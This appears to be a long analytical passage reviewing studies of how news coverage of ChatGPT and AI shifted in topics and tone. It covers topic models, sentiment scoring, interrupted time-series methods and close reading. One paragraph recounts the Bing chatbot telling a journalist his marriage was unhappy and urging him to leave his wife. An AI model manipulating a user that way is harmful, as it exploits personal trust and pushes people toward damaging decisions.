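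BERTopic would probably group the invented headlines "University bans ChatGPT over exam cheating" and "Students caught handing in essays that a chatbot wrote" together, because they mean nearly the same thing even though they share no words. If LDA were given only these two headlines and "Italy bans ChatGPT over privacy", it would pair the two about bans, because they share three words. It would do better with thousands of full articles, since "exam", "students" and "essays" often occur in the same text.

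The two methods also count differently. LDA splits an article between topics, whereas BERTopic usually assigns it to one.

| Invented headline | Possible LDA result | Possible BERTopic result |
|---|---|---|
| University bans ChatGPT over exam cheating | 60% education, 40% regulation | Education |
| Students caught handing in essays that a chatbot wrote | 90% education, 10% regulation | Education |
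| Italy bans ChatGPT over privacy | 100% regulation | Regulation |
| **Education's share of the three** | **50%** | **67%** |

Repeating this calculation for every week or month produces a series. All three headlines are about harm or possible harm, but neither method would produce a topic called "risk". Researchers have to decide, partly by judgement, which topics stand for it. Piper and Pearman avoided topic models in their comparison of four regions, partly because of known problems with interpreting the results reliably.

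### Companies in February, regulation in May

Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News*, applied BERTopic to 24,827 English-language articles from 703 outlets, published between January 2018 and November 2023. They searched for "large language model", the type of program behind ChatGPT, and for the names of popular models. The software grouped the articles into 100 clusters. Two researchers independently assigned each cluster to one of ten topics based on its typical words and some of its articles, and they agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88). They also dropped about a tenth of the articles that were barely related to the subject.

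| Topic | Articles | Share of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate technological development | 4,798 | 21.6% |
| Regulation and security | 4,031 | 18.1% |
| Business uses | 3,177 | 14.3% |
| Education | 2,710 | 12.2% |
| Labour and work | 1,925 | 8.7% |
| Content creation | 1,117 | 5.0% |
| Finance | 1,049 | 4.7% |
| Healthcare | 1,043 | 4.7% |
| Politics | 1,008 | 4.5% |
| Miscellaneous | 1,371 | 6.2% |

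These shares come from the article counts, because several percentages in the paper don't match its own counts.

Xian and colleagues found that articles on corporate development spiked in the weeks dated 12 and 19 February 2023, and articles on regulation and security in the week dated 7 May. They suggest that Google's and Microsoft's chatbot announcements on 6 and 7 February led to the first spike, and a White House meeting with technology executives on 4 May led to the second. The weekly dates are all Sundays, so they may mark the end of each week rather than the start, in which case coverage rose within days of the events. The week ending on 7 May also included the news that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Business and education were also among the four largest topics, but the researchers chart their weekly numbers and don't identify a peak for either.

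Coverage of products came first and regulation three months later, which roughly matches the popular account. But the chart shows numbers of articles, not shares, and other counts also found heavy ChatGPT coverage of every kind in May. Xian and colleagues don't report that regulation stayed at a higher level after its surge. The regulation topic is also broader than risk coverage. Several of its clusters concern cybersecurity, and its positive articles often contain words such as "team" and "solution", which suggests that some are about products that protect against hackers.

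A longer series gives some idea of what happened after May. Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the collection of 293,729 articles for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European Parliament. The articles are in many languages and date from January 2022 to July 2025. The researchers grouped them by meaning, had GPT-4o label each cluster from its headlines, and published the main labels for the busiest months.

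By a rough count, none of the seven labels for January and February 2023 mentions a danger, a ban or regulation. In May 2023 four of seven do, including one about Samsung and Apple forbidding employees to use chatbots and another about G7 governments' plans to regulate. The count is one of four in June, none of four in November, one of five in January 2024 and two of eight in May 2024. That looks more like a burst than a lasting shift, but the evidence is weak because the published labels are a selection and each may cover a handful of articles or hundreds.

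The cluster labels are more consistent with coverage spreading to more subjects than with a shift from novelty to risk. In January 2023 they were about ChatGPT's abilities, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and discussions at the Davos meeting of business and political leaders. Demand for computer chips appeared in May 2023, healthcare and mobile phones in January 2024, and film-making in October 2024. Some of this variety may come from the number of articles published. A cluster needs only five articles, so a busy month can produce more small clusters than a quiet one.

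A simple measure of this spread is 1 divided by the sum of the squared topic shares. Two equal topics give 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives only about 1.2. The ten topics in the table give 7.4, so the coverage was about as varied as if seven topics had divided it equally. Monthly figures would show whether coverage really broadened, but neither team reports them.

### A novelty phase read from the volume curve

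Zafar's *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* comes closest to confirming that coverage began with novelty. It covers the first two years after the launch and describes a shift from "novelty-driven coverage" to stable, institutional attention.

The abstract describes this shift as a lifecycle in the volume of coverage and mentions no separate measure of novelty, so the novelty label seems to be an interpretation of the curve. It is a natural one, since many new products get a burst of attention that later settles down, but early alarm or a run of business news would produce the same curve. In China, for example, much of the most widely shared early coverage was about technology companies and their share prices. Measuring novelty directly would require classifying the articles themselves.

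Zafar's data make it difficult to trace a shift from novelty to risk. Zafar used GDELT's metadata, which describe the articles but do not include their full text. According to *Information Extraction From the GDELT Database to Analyse EU Sovereign Bond Markets*, GDELT translates news into English and assigns themes from existing lists, such as one based on the World Bank's subject categories. These lists are likely to include education and governance, two of the themes Zafar found prominent, but they may have no category for enthusiasm about a new chatbot.

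Zafar says the early phase was followed by institutional attention, which is not the same as alarm. It could include a regulator's warning, but also a university's guidelines or a company's training course. If the early phase was about novelty, his result would support the claim that novelty coverage declined, but not that risk coverage replaced it.

Search terms can also change the apparent timing of coverage. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues required a term such as "generative AI" or "large language model" in the headline or roughly the first 300 characters. "ChatGPT" was not on their list, so they would have missed a December 2022 article that described it only as a new chatbot. They found fewer than 1,000 mainstream articles a month throughout 2022 and twelve times as many by June 2023, with a peak in January 2024. Counts based on the name "ChatGPT" peaked in February or May 2023, so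 the later peak probably reflects the shift towards the term "generative AI" as well as continued interest.

The list of terms had odd effects in some languages. One Greek term means artificial intelligence in general, which may be why a label for May 2023 is about the Greek authorities' use of AI to find undeclared swimming pools.

### Neutral and positive wording

Findings from the large collections are more consistent on tone than on topics. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of 20,581 headlines on AI, found the same broad pattern in the year from August 2024 as earlier studies had.

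| Study | What it scored | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues | Articles up to November 2023 | 28% | 66% | 6% |
| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues | Headlines, January 2022 to July 2025 | Largest group | Second largest | Under 30% |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | Headlines, August 2024 to July 2025 | 18.3% | 76.6% | 5.1% |

The rows can't show a trend, because the studies used different material and methods. But none of the studies found mainly negative coverage, and Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues report that positive headlines were the largest group throughout the three and a half years they studied. Their program missed some negative headlines in tests. If it labelled 30% of headlines as negative, the true figure would be about 34%, based on its error rates, which would not change the overall picture much.

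Many of the positive headlines in the European collection reported that start-ups had attracted investment or won prizes. Many of the negative ones reported that start-ups had become insolvent or could not find investors. This is bad news, but not a warning about AI, so the share of negative headlines could rise during a business slump even if there were fewer stories about cheating, fraud or extinction.

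Xian and colleagues calculated the average weekly tone of each of their four largest topics from November 2022 to November 2023, scoring positive articles 1, neutral ones 0 and negative ones −1. Business and corporate development were generally the most positive. Education also leaned positive, while regulation and security stayed around neutral or slightly below. The team describes differences between topics but does not describe a decline within any of them. Because of these differences, a larger share of regulation stories could lower the overall average even if no topic became more negative.

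The scores are rough. The program was trained on tweets, and even on tweets it was only about 74% accurate. It also gave each article a single label, so an article split evenly between praise and criticism might well count as neutral. Some of the 66% labeled neutral may therefore be mixed rather than calm.

*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* nonetheless reports that coverage moved from hype to a more balanced account that recognised emerging concerns. Its data start 20 months after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how the early excitement ended, and only the first four months fall within the chatbot's first two years. Coverage rose in October 2024 and January 2025 and declined gradually in the middle of 2025. Of the paper's five themes, one covered stocks and investment, another covered market growth, and none was mainly about harm. Strongly framed headlines leaned towards opportunities.

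### Frequent risks in neutral articles

In health coverage, tone and risk can diverge widely. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how American news outlets, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit covered health uses of language models, using 21,773 items published between December 2022 and December 2024.

The researchers measured tone with LIWC, the word-counting program that Lewis and colleagues used on journalists' tweets. It scored each item from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), with 50 as neutral. News was the most negative of the five channels, but its average was still neutral.

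Researchers then used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to check for four kinds of risk. The model labeled 78.9% of the news articles as mentioning a risk to the quality of information, such as false or biased answers, and 61.5% as mentioning a risk to individuals, such as job loss or relying too heavily on AI. These percentages are approximate, because the model's labels scored only 0.74 when compared with those of human readers, on a scale where 1 means no errors. Still, most of the articles evidently mentioned some risk, while their wording stayed neutral on average.

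Zhou and colleagues found that discussions rarely gave a thorough account of the risks and tended to report isolated errors. Fewer than 3% of the news articles explained that a language model generates text from probabilities and does not look up facts. A reader could therefore see many reports of false medical answers without learning why chatbots produce them.

Over the two years, the median tone became more positive, with some fluctuations. Zhou and colleagues report this trend for the discussion as a whole and don't give a separate figure for news. News supplied only about a tenth of the items, and Reddit supplied more than half. Scoring tone by counting words can also mislead in health stories, where "pain" or "disease" may lower the score of an article about a successful treatment.

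The trend does not support the idea that coverage became more negative, but it can't rule out a shift toward risk, because the researchers compare named risks only between channels, not over time.

### Publishers and regions

A collection's results also depend on who published the articles. The news database that Xian and colleagues used includes companies' own announcements. PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute press releases, supplied 3,076 items, or one in eight. That is more than three times as many as the *Wall Street Journal*, *USA Today* and the *New York Times* combined.

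Press releases usually present a company's products favourably. On a tone scale from −1 to 1, the group of American local and specialised outlets that includes the two services scored 0.15 points higher than the national newspapers. Xian and colleagues think press releases may partly explain the difference. Press releases may also have enlarged the business topic. If hundreds of software companies announced chatbot features in the summer of 2023, the collection would show more enthusiasm about business uses even if journalists ignored every announcement.

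The European study separated its mainstream articles from 4,813 others, published by sites that European officials or fact-checkers had linked to false information. In the first half of 2023, mainstream outlets mostly praised the technology and welcomed efforts to regulate it, while some of these sites predicted mass unemployment or human extinction. These articles made up under 2% of the collection, so they could hardly affect its average. But a researcher who gathered articles from widely shared links might find many more of them, and so find the coverage more alarmed.

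Countries differed in what they covered. In the articles that Xian and colleagues collected, the leading topics were:

| Country of publication | Leading topic | Share of the country's articles |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Business uses | 21% |
| India | Corporate technological development | 38% |
| United Kingdom | Regulation and security | 31% |
| Australia | Regulation and security | 22% |
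| Canada | Regulation and security | 35% |

Indian outlets published a third of all the articles on corporate development, and Indian newspapers followed American technology companies closely. Much of the February spike in that topic may therefore have come from India.

Zafar found cautious optimism in worldwide coverage overall, with a more positive tone in South and East Asia and more scepticism about regulation in Western media. Sources in Hindi, Urdu and Spanish were more optimistic than those in Arabic and Russian. *Cross-platform social dynamics* explains that GDELT's overall tone score is the percentage of positive words in an article minus the percentage of negative ones. An article of 500 words with 20 positive and 15 negative words would score 4 − 3 = 1. If Zafar used this score, it reflects the whole article, including any war or crime mentioned alongside ChatGPT. Differences between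 languages may also come partly from machine translation.

Piper and Pearman compared AI stories with stories on other subjects and found that North American newspapers seem gloomier about most things. They also had language models state the moral of each AI story and looked for morals of caution, such as responsibility or risk. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have one than articles from China, India and the Middle East, but the gap fell to 5.0 points when the researchers adjusted for tone. They concluded that a general habit of negative reporting explains most of the difference, and concern about AI itself explains much less.

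This conclusion may be too strong. In their published instructions, Piper and Pearman ask the models how each story represents AI, not how negative the story is overall. Adjusting for the answers therefore removes some of the concern about AI that the test was meant to isolate. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence of a general habit, but it has a related weakness because the models had to judge how AI came across in articles that barely mention it.

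With regional differences this large, a worldwide average can change because the mix of regions changes, even if tone within each region stays the same (a composition effect). If about 33% of articles are negative in North America and 14% elsewhere, the overall negative share would drop from about 25% to 22% when North American articles fell from 60% to 40% of a collection. If the North American proportion grew instead, the world's press would appear to be turning against AI.

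## Series that begin years before ChatGPT

Most of the collections described so far begin after ChatGPT's launch or less than a year before it, so they can't show how coverage was already changing. Nguyen and Hekman found that AI news grew more critical from 2010 to 2021, so some of the change after the launch may be a continuation of that trend.

### Fitting the older trend first

Public health researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new law. Italy banned smoking in public places on 10 January 2005, but hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies might have been rising or falling anyway. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) uses the ban to explain the *interrupted time series* design. Researchers fit a line to the monthly data from before an event, extend it past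 the event and compare the later data with it. In Italy, admissions fell to about 11% below the extended line.

Applied to news coverage, the model is

y = a + b·time + c·after + d·(time since launch)·after

Here y is whatever the researchers measure each month, such as the percentage of AI stories that are about risk. "Time" counts the months since the series began, and "after" is 0 before the launch and 1 from the launch onwards, which switches off the last two terms for the earlier months. A computer estimates the other four numbers:

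- *a* is the level at the start of the series.
- *b* is the change per month before the launch.
- *c* is the jump at the launch, compared with where the old trend was heading.
- *d* is the change in the trend itself, so that coverage moves by b + d per month after the launch.

In an invented example, risk stories make up 20% of AI coverage in the first month of a two-year series and gain half a percentage point every month. ChatGPT launches at the start of the second year. The share averages 22.75% in the first year and 28.75% in the second, so a simple before-and-after comparison shows a rise of six points. But the line fitted to the first year is 20 + 0.5 × time. Eighteen months after the start, it predicts 20 + 9 = 29%, which is the actual share in that month. Every other month also falls on the line, so c and d are both zero, and the trend that began before the launch accounts for the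 whole six-point rise.

Other patterns can produce the same gap, and the model tells them apart.

| Invented pattern | Average before | Average after | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise throughout | 22.75% | 28.75% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat, then a lasting jump | 20% | 26% | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Flat, then a climb | 20% | 26% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Flat, then a jump that fades | 20% | 26% | 0 | 11.5 | −1 |

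If the popular account of ChatGPT coverage is right, d should be positive, because risk stories should make up a growing share of coverage after the launch. Felix Simon's hype cycle is closer to a jump that fades.

Monthly figures scatter around any trend line, so the method needs many months of data before and after the event. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other (*autocorrelation*), so 24 monthly figures contain less information than 24 independent ones, and a test that ignores this will produce too many false positives. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise researchers to decide in advance whether they expect a jump, a new trend or both, because anyone who tries every shape is likely to find one that fits by chance.

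### Technology outlets from 2006 to 2024

*A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media*, by Jain and Ranganathan, starts earlier than any other study that also covers the period after ChatGPT's launch. It covers 22,230 articles published between 2006 and July 2024 in ten outlets, including TechCrunch, *Wired* and The Verge. Jain and Ranganathan took the articles from each outlet's own AI section rather than searching for a phrase. This catches stories with unusual wording, but the outlets opened these sections at different times, so the mix of outlets changes over the years.

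The collection has 824 articles from before 2016, 12,851 from 2016 to ChatGPT's launch and 8,555 from after it. By a rough calculation, output grew from about 155 articles a month between 2016 and the launch to about 430 a month afterward.

A language model trained on tweets estimated how positive, neutral and negative each article was, as three shares that add up to 100%. Between 2022 and 2024 the average positive and negative shares both rose, so the neutral share must have fallen. Jain and Ranganathan call this growing emotional polarisation. Some articles may have become more enthusiastic and others more hostile, or individual articles may have contained more of both. Either way, criticism did not simply replace praise, contrary to the popular account. In the Netherlands, Dubèl and colleagues found that neutral wording became more common, but they scored only sentences that named ChatGPT.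 About 60% of the technology articles from after the launch don't mention ChatGPT.

The monthly figures fit the popular account even less well. In January 2023, when ChatGPT was still new, the positive and negative shares were about equal. By April, the month after the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, the average article was mostly positive. The positive share reached 67% in April 2024, but by July more than half of the average article was negative.

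Swings of that size within three months are hard to explain as a change in journalists' attitudes. They may come partly from the mix of outlets, since TechCrunch, which published the most articles, was strongly positive and Gizmodo was more negative than positive. Jain and Ranganathan say they normalised the averages to stop prolific sites from skewing them, but the method they describe, dividing by the number of articles, produces an ordinary average. The swings also make it risky to compare any two dates. Judging by those months alone, the technology press would seem to have warmed to AI between January 2023 and April 2024, and to have turned against it by that July.

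Business and investment, already one of the most common topics, became the most common after ChatGPT's launch. Governance and regulation, which first emerged as a topic between 2016 and 2022, also moved up the ranking. Both shifts are plausible given how active regulators and investors were in 2023, but the method makes their size uncertain.

Jain and Ranganathan trained a separate topic model on each of the three periods, so the "machine learning" topic before the launch may not cover the same kinds of articles as the one after it. To match topics across periods, they converted each topic's 50 most frequent words into numbers that represent meaning, and treated two topics as the same if their cosine similarity (1 is a perfect match) was above 0.9. But the published word lists include "he", "these" and "would", which are common in stories on any subject and make any two lists look more alike.

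They also tuned each model's settings separately, including one that controls how many topics the model spreads an article across. An article counted towards a topic if at least 25% of it belonged there. If a model spreads each article across more topics, fewer articles will reach that threshold, even if journalists write as before.

The biggest difficulty is that in November 2022 Jain and Ranganathan switched to a different model for sorting articles into topics. Negative sentiment rose by nearly 10% at the switch in articles about business and investment and in those about machine learning, and it rose most steeply in articles about governance. They attribute this to ChatGPT, but the rise may only reflect a change in which articles each topic contained. They also credit ChatGPT with the 226% growth of the "natural language" topic between January and November 2022, though ChatGPT came out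 on the last day of that period.

A fixed set of categories would avoid much of this. Shim, Kreutner and Strohmaier (2026), in *Long-Term Topic Dynamics in U.S. News Coverage*, had a similar problem with 18 separate models of headlines from 2001 to 2024. They used a language model to place every topic in one of eleven broad categories, such as health or technology, and had two people check a sample of 570. The two people's labels agreed well with the language model's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Categories such as "regulation", "business" and "harm to users" could also make the technology articles comparable.

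### American news from 2018 to 2024

*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, analysed 14,752 articles from 14 American newspapers, magazines and news sites. Paluch preregistered the hypotheses and statistical models, and expected the tone of AI coverage to become more positive. It became more negative, so Paluch is unlikely to have chosen the analysis to get the expected result.

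Paluch measured tone with the word-counting program LIWC and used a second dictionary to count words that express hopeful or fearful expectations. Paluch then put the hopeful and fearful scores on a common scale and subtracted the fearful score from the hopeful one to get an index of *foresight*, which is higher when an article's language about the future leans towards opportunity. The statistical model gave each outlet its own baseline, much as in the Dutch study.

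The results are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Tone | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Change per year, 2018–2024 | −0.031 (−0.039 to −0.023) | +0.026 (0.016 to 0.037) |
| Change in daily trend at GPT-1's release | −0.020 (−0.052 to 0.012) | −0.023 (−0.060 to 0.013) |
| Change in daily trend at GPT-3's release | −0.044 (−0.076 to −0.011) | −0.011 (−0.042 to 0.021) |
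| Change in daily trend at ChatGPT's release | −0.015 (−0.043 to 0.014) | −0.004 (−0.039 to 0.031) |

The yearly decline in tone is small but clear, and adds up to about 0.22 standard deviations over seven years. If scores follow a bell curve, an average article at the end of 2024 would have been more negative than about 59% of articles from early 2018, up from 50% had tone not changed, a difference few readers would notice. Over the same period, language about the future became more hopeful by nearly as much. Paluch suggests that journalists came to treat AI as more consequential and more in need of regulation, while also writing more about what it might achieve.

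The decline can't be attributed to ChatGPT, because Paluch fitted a single straight line through all seven years, which include 59 months before the launch and 25 after it. The line would look much the same whether tone had fallen steadily since 2018 or held level until 2022 and then dropped. Paluch has published the data and scripts, so someone could fit the interrupted time-series model to the whole series.

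### The month after each release

Paluch tested for a change around the releases of ChatGPT and two earlier OpenAI language models, GPT-1 (June 2018) and GPT-3 (May 2020), but only within 30 days on either side. The test compares the daily trend in the month after each release with the trend in the month before. The difference between the two is d in the interrupted time-series model. The test found no significant change in overall tone for ChatGPT.

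This is weak evidence that nothing happened. The confidence interval includes a change of −0.043 per day, which after 30 days would leave tone 1.3 standard deviations below its previous trend, about six times the whole decline over seven years. The window also ends on 30 December 2022, before most outlets began covering ChatGPT heavily. Paluch reports no estimate of c, the sudden jump on the release date, because the hypothesis concerned trends.

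The significant result for GPT-3 is odd, because far fewer people noticed that release. Tone rose slightly, but not significantly, in the month before it, then fell by 0.028 standard deviations a day. Other events explain the fall better. The window runs from late April to late June 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic. A Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd three days before GPT-3's release, and during the protests that followed, Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling facial recognition to the police, at least temporarily. Stories about that decision would be AI stories with grim wording, but unrelated to GPT-3.

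Paluch also compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from AllSides, an American company that assesses media bias. Tone declined at about the same rate at left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The foresight index rose 0.06 to 0.07 standard deviations a year faster at centrist outlets than at the others.

Around ChatGPT's launch, the daily trend in tone improved by 0.018 standard deviations at left-leaning outlets and by 0.010 at centrist ones, but worsened by 0.034 at right-leaning ones. The overall result could therefore obscure favorable coverage at some outlets and suspicious coverage at others.

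These group results need caution, though. Each group has fewer articles and only a few outlets, which would normally make its margin of error wider than the margin for all outlets together. Instead, the groups' margins are only about half as wide or less. For GPT-1, the estimated change of −0.258 in the daily trend at centrist outlets is not believable, because it would amount to more than seven standard deviations within a month. Paluch had removed every article more than three standard deviations from the average, so that estimate probably comes from very few articles.

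Paluch planned a measure of fear, which would have been the most useful for testing whether coverage shifted to risk. The preregistration lists a third index, anticipation minus fear, but the thesis reports results only for tone and foresight.

### Stories that say only "ChatGPT"

Paluch searched for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so the collection excludes stories that use only "AI" or "ChatGPT". This probably mattered less before 2022, when few AI products were famous enough for journalists to name without explanation, as they could later do with ChatGPT.

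Paluch notes that the missing stories may have made the estimated changes too small. They could also have made a change appear where there was none. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outlet publishes 60 light stories and 40 serious ones about AI every month, and that in 2021 all of them use the phrase "artificial intelligence". By 2023, half of the light stories say only "ChatGPT", while the serious ones, on subjects such as regulation, still use the full phrase. The search then finds 30 light stories and 40 serious ones. The serious share has risen from 40% to 57%, and the average tone has probably become more negative, even though the outlet still publishes the same mix of stories.

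The error could equally be in the opposite direction if the stories that said only "ChatGPT" were about cheating students. Repeating the search with "ChatGPT", "generative AI" and "large language model" would show the direction, but Paluch neither planned nor reported that check.

### Headlines on every subject

Even an accurate measure of how AI coverage has changed can mislead if the tone of news in general is changing too. American headlines grew more negative between 2000 and 2019. *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* (Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt, 2022) used language models to label 23 million headlines from 47 popular outlets over that period. The share of headlines expressing fear rose by 150%, anger by 104% and sadness by 54%, while the share of neutral headlines fell by 30%. The decline in tone steepened after about 2010.

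The outlets in that collection change over time, since some, such as Breitbart, did not exist in 2000. Rozado and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 18 outlets that were present in every year and found much the same trends. The program's labels for single headlines are rough, matching human labels of emotion only 39% of the time, though two people agreed with each other only 36% of the time. In simulations, averages of 100 headlines a year could not track a known trend, while averages of 10,000 tracked it well for every emotion except surprise, which the researchers dropped. Collections of AI stories are often closer to 100 headlines a year than to 10,000, especially when researchers divide them by outlet and month.

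Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *The evolution of online news headlines*, found the same drift towards negative wording in about 40 million English-language headlines from around the world. The drift appeared at outlets of different political leanings and quality, and overall across the sections of the *New York Times*, so a change in the subjects covered is unlikely to be the cause. They also found that the titles of 2.3 million scientific papers became more positive over time. The trend in the news is therefore unlikely to come from the scoring program or from a change in written English as a whole.

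Both teams suspect that competition for clicks plays a part. Nickl and colleagues cite experiments on the website Upworthy in which negative headlines attracted more clicks. An editor who learned this after 2013 would write a darker headline about a chatbot in 2023 than about a driverless car in 2013, without thinking any worse of the technology.

News on at least one other subject was also negative in the years around ChatGPT's launch. *Monitoring Canada's Health Care Polycrisis Through News Headline Analysis* tracked Canadian headlines about health care by month from 2020 to 2025 and found generally negative sentiment, with dips during crises. Two scoring programs produced similar monthly patterns, but one gave lower scores than the other in 57 of 58 months. The choice of program may therefore affect how negative coverage appears more than when its tone appears to change.

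It is unknown how much of the decline Paluch measured reflects this general trend. If the tone of all American news had fallen by 0.03 standard deviations a year, the general trend would account for the whole decline in AI coverage. But Rozado and colleagues used a different program and scored headlines only through 2019, so their figures can't simply be subtracted from Paluch's.

### Changes at dates when nothing happened

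Researchers can check a supposed launch effect by running the same test on dates when no effect should appear. Brogly and McElroy (2025) did this in *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, using 451 million headlines and links from 26,212 news websites, collected between September 2016 and June 2023. They tested whether journalists' use of ChatGPT or Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, had changed how they wrote headlines on any subject.

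The researchers measured 175 features, such as how often headlines contain pronouns, dates or people's names, and fitted interrupted time-series models to each. They used the announcements of GPT-3 and Gopher as control dates because neither should have affected headlines. Few people used GPT-3 at first, and the public could not use Gopher, a Google DeepMind model.

Forty-four features showed no lasting change after ChatGPT or Copilot. Another 104 changed after one or both, but 91 of these (seven out of eight) also changed after the earlier releases used as control dates, so Brogly and McElroy discarded them. The remaining 13 did not change after the control dates.

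They had not corrected for autocorrelation, because fitting hundreds of more complex models would have taken too much time and memory. The missing correction probably explains many of the false alarms, and it is also why the 13 remaining features deserve only moderate confidence. The study is more useful as a warning about method, because headline style drifts all the time and, with enough data, a test can find a "significant" break at almost any date. Paluch's result for GPT-3 may be another such break.

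Other researchers have looked for machine-written text in full articles. If such text is blander or more upbeat than a reporter's own prose, a long series could show a change in tone starting at ChatGPT's launch even if journalists' views of AI stayed the same. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) applied detection programs to more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 and found the first noticeable rise in AI-written opinion pieces in the last quarter of 2022. Local and college newspapers changed most, and major outlets least. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), AI use by ten veteran reporters rose from zero before ChatGPT to 40% in 2025. The researchers chose those ten because a detector had already flagged several of their articles, so the figure is weak evidence about reporters in general.

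### A second subject for comparison

Extending an old trend line can't rule out that other events at about the same time as the launch caused the change in coverage. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2018), in *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies*, call this *history bias* and consider it the main threat to the method. In late 2022, for example, technology companies were laying off thousands of people, and Elon Musk had just taken over Twitter. Either could have made technology reporters gloomier about everything they covered.

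The usual remedy is to add a control series that is exposed to the same outside events but not affected by the launch. *Impact of legislative reform on coercive measure use*, for example, compares child psychiatry in Stockholm, which was subject to a change in the law, with services for young adults in the same region. For news, researchers would score stories about a second subject from the same outlets and months, fit the same equation to them and compare the two sets of c and d. If the share of negative stories jumped at the launch by six percentage points for AI and four for medicine, only two points would be specific to AI.

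According to Lopez Bernal and colleagues, no event should affect only the control series. Cryptocurrency coverage would fail that test because the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so the launch would seem to have made AI coverage kinder by comparison. The launch should not affect the control indirectly either. Social media is a poor choice because reporters who had covered Facebook moved to covering chatbots, and many later stories about social media dealt with AI-generated posts. Medical research with the AI stories removed, or a mix of several science and technology subjects, might work better.

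Neither long series on AI has such a control, since both followed only AI stories. Piper and Pearman compared AI stories with others, but not before and after ChatGPT's launch. The easiest way to add a control would probably be to extend Paluch's study by collecting articles on a second subject from the same 14 outlets for 2018 to 2024 and scoring them with the same dictionaries.

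## Close reading of how the story changed

A tone score can show that AI articles became slightly more negative over several years, but not whether praise and alarm appeared in the same articles, or who voiced them. Researchers who read the articles closely can see this, along with how journalists put a story together. But they usually read hundreds of articles rather than tens of thousands, so their results depend heavily on which ones they choose.

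### Wonder and alarm in one story

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) set out to explain how chatbots came to attract so much hype. The study covers November 2022 to August 2024 and draws on the websites of six chatbot companies, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 *New York Times* articles. The articles came from searches for "ChatGPT", "LLM" (large language model) and "chatbot", which returned 866 results. Bareis removed duplicates and unrelated items by hand and kept articles that focused on what chatbots could do, including interviews with the technology figures.

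In this material, excitement and fear began together. Three days after the launch, Elon Musk tweeted that ChatGPT was "scary good" and that dangerously strong AI was not far off. A week later, the *New York Times* said in a headline that the new chatbots could change the world and asked whether readers could trust them. By then the *Atlantic* had published an essay called "The End of High-School English".

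The best-known example is from February 2023, when the *Times* journalist Kevin Roose published a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted that his marriage was unhappy and urged him to leave his wife for it. The story was both alarming and astonishing because the chatbot seemed so much like a person. Stories about cheating also combine alarm and astonishment, since a chatbot is only useful for cheating if it writes reasonably well. If coders have to give each article one main point, they will record Roose's conversation as either novelty or risk, and their count will miss the other.

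Close reading also reveals wording that a program could easily misclassify. Bareis found that the *Times* often described competition between technology companies as a battle or an arms race, and did so more than the companies' chief executives. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, found similar phrases such as "chatbot wars" in English-language business news that was mostly euphoric about AI. A program that counts negative words may score "war" as negative even when the article describes an exciting market for investors.

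### When a warning sells the product

Bareis argues, more contentiously, that warnings about AI helped to promote it. Anyone who warns that chatbots could lead to human extinction also implies that the technology is enormously powerful. Such a claim attracts attention, which brings in investors and politicians. It also leaves less room for duller questions, such as who owns the data and controls the infrastructure.

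Some of the people who gave the warnings ran the companies that built the systems. In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the "most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". Bareis also points out that no company stopped developing AI after the open letter calling for a pause. If the argument is right, some of the risk coverage in the spring of 2023 was also publicity.

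But some of the people who gave warnings were not selling chatbots. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he spoke out, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction, is a professor. Their warnings could have made chatbots seem more impressive, whatever their motives. It is unclear whether they did, because Bareis did not measure readers' reactions and left out investment and share prices.

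The theory is also difficult to test. According to Bareis, any engagement with people who hype a technology, whether praise or criticism, feeds the hype. A newspaper that published only warnings would then still be producing hype, so a shift in coverage from novelty to risk could never count as evidence against the theory.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit think "hype" is too simple a description of AI coverage. Their study, summarised in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, covers the *New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. They found fascination with ChatGPT, but also tension and uncertainty about where AI was heading. They call this a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over the technology, and journalists both report on the story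 and take part in it. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Bareis treats fear as part of hype, so an anxious article can be full of hype. Magalhães and Smit seem to use the word mainly for enthusiasm, so for them the same article is evidence against hype.

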